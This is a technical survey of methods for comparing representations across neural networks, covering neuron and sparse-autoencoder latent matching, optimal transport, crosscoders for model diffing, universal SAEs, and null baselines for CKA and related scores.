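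They then counted mutual nearest neighbours on about 10 million tokens. The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has only about 10 times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls to about a fifth of its earlier value. The same pattern held in vision models. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, and the trend also vanished when the researchers scrambled the pairing of inputs, so the growth probably doesn't come merely from having more candidates. However, mutual nearest neighbours don't have to meet a minimum correlation, so the count includes weak pairs.

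Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. Rank the features by importance and let feature r be worth r^−β to the network, with β above 1. Let s_r measure how strongly one neuron's activity reflects that feature compared with everything else mixed into it. Isolating the feature gains the network r^−β log(1 + s_r), and the sum of all the s_r can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons, N. The best allocation isolates features up to some rank r₀ and leaves the rest in superposition:

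s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

These amounts add up to roughly a constant times r₀^β. Setting that total equal to the budget makes r₀ grow as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

The model also implies that already isolated features become cleaner as the network grows. In line with this, the effects of matched neurons were concentrated on fewer output tokens in larger language models, while the effects of unmatched neurons showed little concentration at any model size. In one case study, the researchers used a single matched neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 achieved by random selection.

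The theory assumes that networks trained on the same data rank features in the same order, so it can't be evidence that the underlying features are shared. It can explain why matched neurons become a smaller fraction of the total. It also gives a reason not to conclude from an unmatched neuron that the other network lacks its features. Two networks may have the same feature but combine it with different features, so that no single neuron in one behaves like any single neuron in the other.

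### Three similarities between latents

SAEs are meant to undo this mixing, so researchers also apply the matching procedure to latents. Lan and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs trained on different language models. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), Lan's team found that the latents span similar spaces across models, even though the latents themselves can differ.

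Suvorikova and colleagues define three similarities between the latents of two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. In the table, h is a latent's activation, d is its decoder direction scaled to length 1, and E is an average over inputs. The symbol e is the change in the model's output after removing the latent's contribution, h times d.

| Similarity | Definition | Use between two different networks |
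|---|---|---|
| Decoder | dⱼ · dₖ | Only with a map between their spaces |
| Co-activation | E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]) | Possible on paired inputs |
| Causal | E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²) | Possible if their outputs correspond |

Co-activation is the easiest similarity to use for two networks with different spaces, because it needs only shared inputs and, for language models, a common set of text positions. The causal similarity also requires comparable outputs, such as scores for the same class labels or the same vocabulary. Language models with different tokenizers don't have comparable outputs by default.

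Unlike Pearson correlation, the co-activation score does not subtract the means. This makes little difference for latents that are rarely active, but it can give unrelated latents a high score if they are active most of the time. For example, if two unrelated latents each take the value 1 on a random 90 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest, their correlation is zero but their co-activation is 0.9.

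Decoder and co-activation similarities can disagree completely, even with exact reconstruction. Suppose a layer's activations all lie along one direction, with varying strength. An SAE can represent weak activations with one latent and strong activations with another, and both latents will have the same decoder direction. If we compare the latent for weak activations in one copy of this SAE with the latent for strong activations in a second copy, their decoder similarity is 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they are never active together.

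For the opposite case, suppose the activations lie along the diagonal between two perpendicular directions. An SAE can rebuild them with one latent for each direction, both equally active. The two latents then have a co-activation of 1 and a decoder similarity of 0.

If the rest of the network acts linearly, the causal similarity equals the co-activation multiplied by the cosine between the two decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. It therefore can't be larger in magnitude than the co-activation, but it can have the opposite sign. Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large component and differ only in small components that point in opposite directions. If the later layers remove the shared component, only the small components reach the output, so the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

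Suvorikova and colleagues found such a disagreement when they trained five SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for children's stories. With a threshold of 0.7, only about 1 per cent of latents had a counterpart in another SAE when matched by decoder direction, compared with 29 to 31 per cent when matched by co-activation.

### A partner may be a poor match

Ghosh and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on the threshold. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with 5 million tokens of activations and compared them with otherwise identical SAEs trained on 500 million. They matched latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. For one SAE design, the two runs chose the same partner for 66.6 per cent of latents. This is far above chance, since two random one-to-one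 matchings would agree on one latent on average, whatever the size of the dictionaries.

Yet the average cosine between matched decoder directions was only 0.454, and only 2.2 per cent of latents also had cosines above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. With 50 million tokens, 28.9 per cent of latents passed this stricter test, and agreement between the two runs rose to 83.5 per cent.

Automated descriptions of some matched latents suggest that the stricter test removes incorrect matches. In one pair with moderate similarity, the first latent responded to medical words, especially about cancer and research, and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. These are only illustrations, but they show that the Hungarian algorithm can pair the same two latents twice even when they represent different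 features.

Raising the threshold has a cost, because it also removes correct matches when two dictionaries divide a feature differently.

### When one latent becomes several

The French latent that another SAE splits into questions and other sentences need not divide evenly. Suppose the two parts have 64 and 36 per cent of its energy, and each repeats the original's activations on its own sentences. If the original's energy is 1, the average product of its activations with those of the first part is 0.64, so their co-activation is

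0.64 / √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8.

For the second part, it is 0.36 / √0.36 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the first part counts as a match and the second does not. A one-to-one rule would leave the second part unmatched at any threshold, because the original is already matched to the first.

Optimal transport lets a latent have several partners. Each latent has a mass, and the masses in each dictionary add up to 1. A transport plan divides the mass of each latent in the first dictionary among the latents in the second, so that each latent in the second receives exactly its own mass. The best plan maximizes the average similarity between latents, weighted by the mass that moves between each pair.

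If L1 to L3 in the earlier table have masses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and R1 to R3 have masses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the best plan sends all of L2 to R1 and all of L3 to R3. That leaves room for 0.1 in R1 and 0.4 in R2, which L1 fills, so L1 is matched 20 per cent to R1 and 80 per cent to R2.

Khosla and Williams's (2024) soft-matching method gives every unit in a network the same mass, and reduces to one-to-one matching when the two networks have the same number of units. Suvorikova and colleagues instead set each latent's mass to its share of the dictionary's total energy, so rarely used latents count for less.

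In the 64/36 example, using energy as mass sends 64 per cent of the original latent to one part and 36 per cent to the other, as expected. With one latent on the left and two on the right, these masses allow no other plan, even if all three latents are unrelated. Evidence of a match therefore has to come from the similarities, and their weighted average is only 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.73. The average is below 1 because transport compares latents in pairs, while the parts match the original completely only when combined. In a full dictionary, other latents could also receive some of the same mass.

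### When one latent absorbs part of another

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. Suppose one SAE has a latent for animal words and a latent for the word "dog", and both are active on "dog". In a second SAE, the animal latent is inactive on "dog", and the dog latent represents both properties.

If "dog" accounts for 36 per cent of the energy of the first SAE's animal latent, and that SAE's animal and dog latents rise and fall together on the word, then the two SAEs' animal latents have a co-activation of 0.8 and their dog latents have a co-activation of 1. One-to-one matching pairs animal with animal and dog with dog, and both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7, so the result does not show that the second SAE's animal latent misses dogs.

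The transport plan does show the absorption. For these four latents on their own, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the best plan sends exactly the absorbed share, 36 per cent, from the first animal latent to the second dog latent. Decoder directions also hint at it. If the animal and dog directions are perpendicular and contribute equally on "dog", the second dog latent points halfway between them, so its cosine with the first dog latent is only 0.71, even though the two dog latents co-activate perfectly.

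SAE training can favour this arrangement because the standard loss penalises the total size of the activations. Two separate latents, each with activation 1, give a total of 2, while a single latent along the diagonal can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Absorption can therefore appear even if the network itself represents the two properties separately.

### Partial matches can be lopsided

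Transport also describes matches that are neither clean splits nor absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues found a latent in each of two TinyStories-1M SAEs that responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's mass. The percentages differ, although the amount of mass is the same, because the second latent has about 1.8 times as large a share of its dictionary's energy as the first has of its own.

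Whether these two latents match therefore depends on which one the comparison starts from. Almost all of the first latent's activity overlaps with the second's, but nearly half of the second's activity falls outside that overlap. A label written for the second latent could be too broad for the first.

Such percentages also depend on the setting of a penalty that Suvorikova and colleagues add to make the plan unique and easy to compute. The penalty favours spreading mass over many partners. They checked its effect by matching SAEs with themselves, where the answer is known because every latent should keep all its mass. At the setting they used for individual latents, 99.8 per cent of the mass stayed in place in the TinyStories-1M SAEs, about 80 per cent in those for GPT-2, and below 30 per cent in those for Pythia-160M. If a latent in a Pythia SAE appears to have many partial partners, the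 penalty may be the cause.

### Other texts, other matches

Matches based on co-activation can change with the set of texts used. Suvorikova and colleagues tested this by comparing the same TinyStories-1M SAEs on stories about animals and on stories about families. They used a transport cost of 0 for latents with identical activation patterns and 2 for latents that are never active together. The average cost was 1.028 on animal stories and 1.054 on family stories, and all ten pairs of SAEs agreed less on the family stories. The topic's effect on each latent's energy accounted for about 64 per cent of the gap, and its effect on which latents were active together accounted for the rest.

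The gap is small, and the researchers found no clear difference between the topics when they tested ten SAEs each for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model. But across these larger models, between 55 and 73 of every 120 transported fractions they tested differed significantly between animal and family stories, so an overall score can stay the same while the individual matches behind it change.

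A sample of inputs can also miss rare ones that matter. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues, each document had a 0.5 per cent chance of belonging to one influential type. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained no document of that type, and in all 145 the confidence intervals missed at least one of the true values. The intervals reflected only the variation among the documents in the sample, so they did not account for the missing type. Similarly, a latent for a rare property may be inactive on every text a researcher has chosen.

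### Agreement hidden by superposition

Similarity falls when one dictionary splits a feature across several latents, and also when a neuron carries several features, which is called superposition. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculated how far scores can fall even if two networks have the same features. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature and a neuron in the other mixes that feature equally with two others, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58, assuming the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. If neurons in one network combine features (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while neurons in the other combine (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best-matched pairs share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

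A method that recovered the original features perfectly would raise these correlations to 1. Longon and colleagues tested whether SAEs come close, starting with small networks in which they could see the features. Each network had to reconstruct 64 features, which were each present 10 per cent of the time, from 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds and confirmed from the weights that the two arranged their shared features differently. For almost every neuron, the most similar arrangement of features in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

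They then trained an SAE on each network and compared the latents instead of the neurons, using soft matching. Agreement rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and came close to 1 at 32, where both networks represented nearly all the features. It fell for the networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because they had few features in common.

Results for full-sized image classifiers were also mostly positive. The researchers compared two versions of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and two of ViT-B/16, a transformer, at a middle and a late layer. Using latents instead of neurons raised agreement at both layers of the transformer and at the late layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at ResNet50's middle layer. The researchers suggest that features in that layer may already be fairly separate, so the errors an SAE introduces outweigh the benefit.

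A different test supports this explanation. Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's neurons from another network, and the other network's latents generally predicted them better than its neurons did. Predicting latents from latents usually scored lower than predicting neurons from neurons, possibly because the errors of the two SAEs added up.

The features in the small networks were known, so the rise in agreement could be traced to them. Nobody can make that check in ResNet50 or the transformer, where Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of uncovering existing ones. If so, two SAEs trained with the same objective might agree partly because they impose similar structure on different networks.

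## Training one dictionary for two networks

Separately trained SAEs can divide the same features differently, which makes their latents harder to match. A crosscoder is a single SAE trained on the activations of both networks at once. The networks share one set of latents, so no matching step is needed.

### One activation, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method to compare layers as well as models. For two networks with activation vectors h₁ and h₂ on the same input, a crosscoder computes

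z = ReLU(U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + b),  ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁,  ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂.

Latent j has a single activation, zⱼ, but two decoder directions, d₁ⱼ and d₂ⱼ, one in each network's space. The loss is

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖d₁ⱼ‖ + ‖d₂ⱼ‖).

The penalty includes the norms (lengths) of the decoder directions because the crosscoder could otherwise shrink its activations and lengthen its decoders to compensate.

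For the two-neuron networks A and C, a crosscoder could use one latent for the French count, with directions (1, 0) in A and (0.6, 0.8) in C, and another for the digit count, with directions (0, 1) in A and (−0.8, 0.6) in C. This doesn't require finding the rotation between the two spaces first. The two French directions share a latent because they are active on the same inputs, regardless of where they point.

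If only one network represents a feature, its latent needs a decoder direction only in that network. Researchers therefore sort latents by their decoder norms. To compare a base model with a version fine-tuned for chat, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used the score

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

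They called latents base-only if Δ was below 0.1, shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it was above 0.9.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand latents specific to each model. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had changed how the model used these concepts.

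The score also depends on scale. Network D doubles A's French count, so the decoder norms would be 2 for D and 1 for A, and the score would be 0.75, outside the shared range. Rescaling the activations before training can reduce this problem.

### When the penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive

The penalty helps separate the latents into clear groups. Suppose a feature always contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. If the latent's activation is 1, a base decoder of norm n adds (0.4 − n)² + λn to the loss. At λ = 1, this is smallest when n = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a norm of 0.5, so Δ is 1 and the latent looks chat-only, although the base model has the feature at 40 per cent of the chat model's strength.

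A penalty on the combined norm, √(‖d_chat‖² + ‖d_base‖²), would instead give norms of about 0.54 and 0.21, keeping the ratio at 0.4. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the norms separately encourages exclusive latents, while a combined norm does not produce them.

Minder and colleagues call this artifact complete shrinkage. They also identify latent decoupling, in which the base model's share of a concept ends up in other latents. For example, if both models have a concept, the crosscoder could represent it with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together. If each decoder has norm 1 and each activation is z, the penalty is 2λz either way, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

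To detect these artifacts, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's contribution to the chat model, zⱼd_chat, and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖βzⱼd_chat − h_base‖², summed over inputs.

A similar fit to the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, it would be 0.4 if no other features interfered. The researchers then repeated the test on two parts of the base activations, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. Shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, because other latents supply it.

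The researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the standard L1 penalty, the crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents. Most were not chat-specific under the researchers' thresholds, which required ratios below 0.2 for the error and 0.5 for the reconstruction. Some had a base-only twin with a cosine similarity of 1.

To fix this, the researchers used BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, ranked by activation times the sum of the latent's decoder norms. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes a useful base decoder to zero. BatchTopK also discourages duplicating a shared concept, because the two latents would use up two of the limited number of active places. This crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most were chat-specific. At every threshold, its 3,176 highest-scoring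 latents passed the test at a higher rate than the 3,176 from the L1 version.

They also tested whether the scores identified latents that affect behaviour. They added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Near the start of a response, the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, and the lower-scoring half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half reduced it no more than the lower-scoring half. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling identified the more effective ones, so an L1 crosscoder can still be useful if researchers don't rely on its norms.

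Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, the reconstruction errors contained at least as much of that difference as the latents did. Minder and colleagues also point out that you can't tell from a crosscoder whether chat training created a concept or changed the contexts in which an existing one is active.

BatchTopK also has a weakness when a single direction accounts for most of the variance in a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that ordinary BatchTopK SAEs reconstruct such a direction from different latents in each run. In GPT-2, they took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage and looked for close counterparts in other runs. On average, only 17.5 per cent had one under BatchTopK, compared with 100 per cent under an L1 penalty. L1 penalizes a group of partly aligned latents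 more than one aligned latent, while BatchTopK doesn't. Good overall reconstruction doesn't rule the problem out. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. They did not test crosscoders, but a crosscoder trained on such layers could have the same problem.

A null baseline can show how many exclusive latents training produces when there is no difference to find. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare text from different periods and languages, warns that decoder norms can overstate how specific a latent is. It therefore also trains a null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as the main one.

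### When limited room favours shared latents

The objective can also err in the other direction, by favoring shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces reconstruction error for both networks, so its net benefit is also doubled. If the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, most of its latents go to shared features, and each exclusive latent has to cover more features.

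The researchers reproduced this with synthetic data. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 features, but not when 4,096 latents had to represent 450. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Exclusive latents became more interpretable when the researchers set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared and gave these identical decoders in both models and a lower penalty.

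Their synthetic data suggested another source of exclusive latents. When two models had the same feature but rarely used it on the same inputs, the crosscoder represented it with an exclusive latent for each model.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder takes the opposite approach and reserves places for exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, designed it for networks with different architectures. They divide the latents into a shared set S and exclusive sets E₁ and E₂, and minimise

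‖h₁ − Σ zⱼd₁ⱼ‖² + ‖h₂ − Σ zⱼd₂ⱼ‖²,

plus an auxiliary term. The first sum runs over S and E₁, and the second over S and E₂. A latent in E₁ therefore can't help to reconstruct the second network, and errors there don't affect its training.

On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to dictionary features reserved for one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

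For real models, they needed a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models by adding the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's. An AI judge rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, latents from the reserved sets scored 5 more often than the most lopsided latents of a standard crosscoder, and scored 1 less often. A latent could also score high because the linear map translates a rare feature badly.

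The method found differences in behaviour. One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority. Steering with either latent had almost no effect on the other model. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model revealed a difference the researchers had not expected, a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe.

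These were a small selection, though, and most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Llama latent also did not appear in every training run. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) likewise warns that many latents in the reserved places represent shared concepts. Researchers choose the number of exclusive latents in advance, so that number can't show how much two models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations, since Llama may well have a concept of the Party's positions without a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's.

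### Opposite directions in unrelated spaces

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two small language models trained from scratch on the same data. One is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and the other is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each latent's decoder directions for the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper concludes that the standard objective overstates shared structure when models differ substantially.

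They then used BatchTopK and designated some latents as shared, giving each the same decoder for both models. This crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance. It had 910 latents specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones, but the norms no longer fell into three clear groups. The shared latents that had not been designated in advance still did not have high cosine similarity between their two decoders, and some had decoders that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

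These cosines are weak evidence against sharing. Directions in a base model and its fine-tuned version are roughly comparable because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, but comparing directions in two models trained from scratch requires a map between their spaces. A cosine near −1 is still surprising, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues do not explain it. Forcing shared latents to have identical decoders has the same problem, because it assumes that a concept has the same direction in two unrelated spaces.

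### One concept in images and text

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in a common space, so directions for the two can be compared. Researchers often train one SAE, with one decoder, on both kinds of input, which assumes that a concept has the same direction in each. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained separate SAEs on images and captions, then found the latent in each SAE that best identified each of 65 kinds of object. The mean cosine distance between the paired directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

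When features are sparse enough and the SAE has at least two latents per concept, reconstruction provably works best if each concept's image and text directions get separate latents. The same concept then looks like two modality-specific ones. With fewer latents, the SAE has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that are close together, even if they represent different concepts.

Some researchers add a term to the loss that rewards a latent for being active on both an image and its caption. Lee and colleagues calculated the term's effect for a single concept whose image and caption directions have cosine ρ. The SAE keeps a separate latent for each direction until the term's weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), then switches to one latent halfway between them. For directions 60 degrees apart, the switch comes at a weight of about 0.67, and the shared latent then misses a quarter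 of the energy in each modality. The weight doesn't change how the model represents the concept, so whether the concept counts as shared depends on the weight the researcher chose.

Training separate SAEs and matching their latents afterwards worked better in most tests. With CLIP, this method ranked the correct caption for an image first 16 per cent of the time, compared with 6.1 per cent for one SAE and 7.1 per cent for the better of two alignment losses. That alignment loss classified images slightly better, at 26.6 against 25.1 per cent, but had a higher reconstruction error. A crosscoder has a decoder for each system, so it doesn't force the two directions together in this way.

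### Letting each network choose its own latents

A crosscoder latent has only one activation, so it can't reveal whether each network would have activated it alone. A universal SAE can, because it has a separate encoder for each network. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 6,144 latents on three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). At each training step, they picked one model i at random, encoded its activations and used the result to reconstruct all three models:

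zᵢ = TopK(Uᵢ(hᵢ − bᵢ)),  loss = Σₖ ‖hₖ − Dₖzᵢ‖.

Each latent therefore had to be useful for predicting the other models as well as its own. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models. The researchers also counted how often each latent was active in the models together, because equal frequency doesn't show that it responded to the same parts of the same images. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened in 50 to 80 per cent of cases. A few latents were active only in DinoV2, including some for converging perspective lines.

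Only 23 to 38 per cent of the universal latents, depending on the model, had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5 in an SAE trained on that model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that joint training can reveal concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds can also learn many different latents, and joint training favours latents that predict the activations of several models. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the models have these extra concepts as distinct features.

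*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) imposed agreement more directly. It adds up each latent's scores from DINO and from CLIP's image and text encoders, then activates the latents with the highest totals for all three. It scored 0.80 on a measure of overlap between the concepts that a latent represents in different models, compared with 0.22 for a universal SAE. Much of this improvement may come from the selection rule, which prevents different latents from being activated for different models.

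Ognev and colleagues tested how much agreement remains without such a rule. Their SharedSAE covers four language models from different families. During training, it selects latents using all four models jointly half the time and one randomly picked model the other half. For each latent, the researchers found the 50 text positions where it was most active in each model, and counted how many were common to all four. The median was 33.5 when latents were selected jointly and 31.5 when they were selected for each model separately. For a version of SPARC trained on the same models, the median fell from 34 to 0, largely because one model used only about a quarter of the dictionary under separate selection. SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards had a median of 13.5.

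SharedSAE's agreement thus persists without joint selection, but it still depends on the training objective. In an earlier version, the researchers removed the part of the loss that rewards using one model's latents to reconstruct another. Each model's latents still reconstructed that model almost as well as before, but the median overlap fell from 20 positions to 10. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same models about equally well but give different estimates of how much the models share.

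A shared latent shows that one pattern of activity helps to reconstruct the activations of both networks. If each network's encoder also finds the latent on its own, the networks contain similar information about when the feature is present, but they may use that information differently. In SharedSAE, scores for how clearly a description fits a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for the latents' effects on the output correlated at only 0.48.

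## Whether whole representation spaces agree

Crosscoders and universal SAEs pair parts of two networks, and how many good pairs they can find depends on how similarly the networks arrange their inputs as a whole. If every feature of one network had a counterpart of the same strength in the other, with the same angles between directions, the distance between any two inputs would be the same in both spaces. But a vision model might place a photograph of a car near photographs of other cars in the same pose, while a language model places the caption near captions about the same make of car. Both models separate cars from other things, but they divide cars into different groups, so a latent for one of the vision model's groups may have no partner in the language model. A few features can match even when the rest do not, but most fine-grained concepts can carry over only if the two arrangements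 agree in detail.

### Three scores for the same two spaces

Three common scores compare representation spaces by how inputs relate to one another within each space, without fitting a map between the spaces. The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each space, then correlates the two lists of distances. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank correlation, so only the order of the distances affects the result.

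Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares covariances. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, gives the linear version for two representations u and v of the same inputs as

CKA(u, v) = ‖Cov(u, v)‖² / (‖Cov(u)‖ ‖Cov(v)‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Directions with a large variance dominate the score.

The third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds each input's k nearest inputs in each of the two spaces, then averages over all inputs the fraction of neighbours that the two sets share. The rule that pairs neurons when each is the other's best match has the same name, but here the neighbours are inputs within one space.

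Rotating a space or enlarging it uniformly changes none of the three scores, but stretching it in one direction can change all of them. For example, network A places a sentence with no French words or digits at (0, 0), one with two French words at (2, 0), and one with three digits at (0, 3). Network D doubles the French count, which moves the second sentence to (4, 0) and leaves the other two in place. The first sentence is therefore closest to the one with French words in A, but closest to the one with digits in D.

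| Measure | What it compares | What else it ignores | Score for A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (ranks) | Order of all distances | Any change that keeps the distances in order | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | Covariances | A shift of the whole space | 0.88 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Who is nearest to whom | Any change that keeps each input's neighbours | 0.67 |

The rotated network C scores 1 against A on all three measures. A and D contain the same two features, so a score below 1 does not rule out a perfect match between features. The three measures don't share a common scale, so 0.88 on one does not mean more agreement than 0.67 on another.

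### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

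Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They also paired vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, comparing each image's 10 nearest images with its caption's 10 nearest captions. The overlap rose steadily with how well the language model predicted text, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

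They also offered a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some models learn by predicting which observations occur together. In an idealised case, the dot product of their representations of a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one caption, captions would occur together exactly as often as the matching images. Both models would then learn the same table of dot products.

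Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and many pictures fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that the argument fails in that case, and suggested that the amount of information two inputs share limits how well their representations can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the scores. Kutlu describes a later proof by Balestriero and LeCun (2026) for one family of models. These models learn the same representation up to a rotation when trained separately on different modalities, provided that each training pair consists of two independent observations of the same scene.

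### How unrelated networks get a high score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width. Take two unrelated systems with dₓ and dᵧ coordinates, all independent and with variance 1. The true covariance between the systems is zero, but in a sample of n inputs each entry of the covariance matrix has an average square of 1/(n − 1). The matrix has dₓdᵧ entries, so on average

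‖Cov(x, y)‖² = dₓdᵧ / (n − 1).

Two systems of pure noise, each with 1,024 coordinates, have a CKA score of about 0.5 when compared on 1,024 inputs. With 100,000 inputs, they score about 0.01. Real layers vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance score but does not bring it to zero.

With k neighbours among n inputs, the mutual nearest neighbours score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), whatever the width of the representations. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

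The other cause of inflated scores is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score tends to be higher by chance alone. If the models have L₁ and L₂ layers, this inflation is at most proportional to √log(L₁L₂), under mild assumptions about how the chance scores vary.

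Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a shuffled null baseline. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, use the same shuffle for every layer, and again record the best score over all pairs of layers. After repeating this many times, they take a threshold τ that unrelated pairs would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ,

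where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

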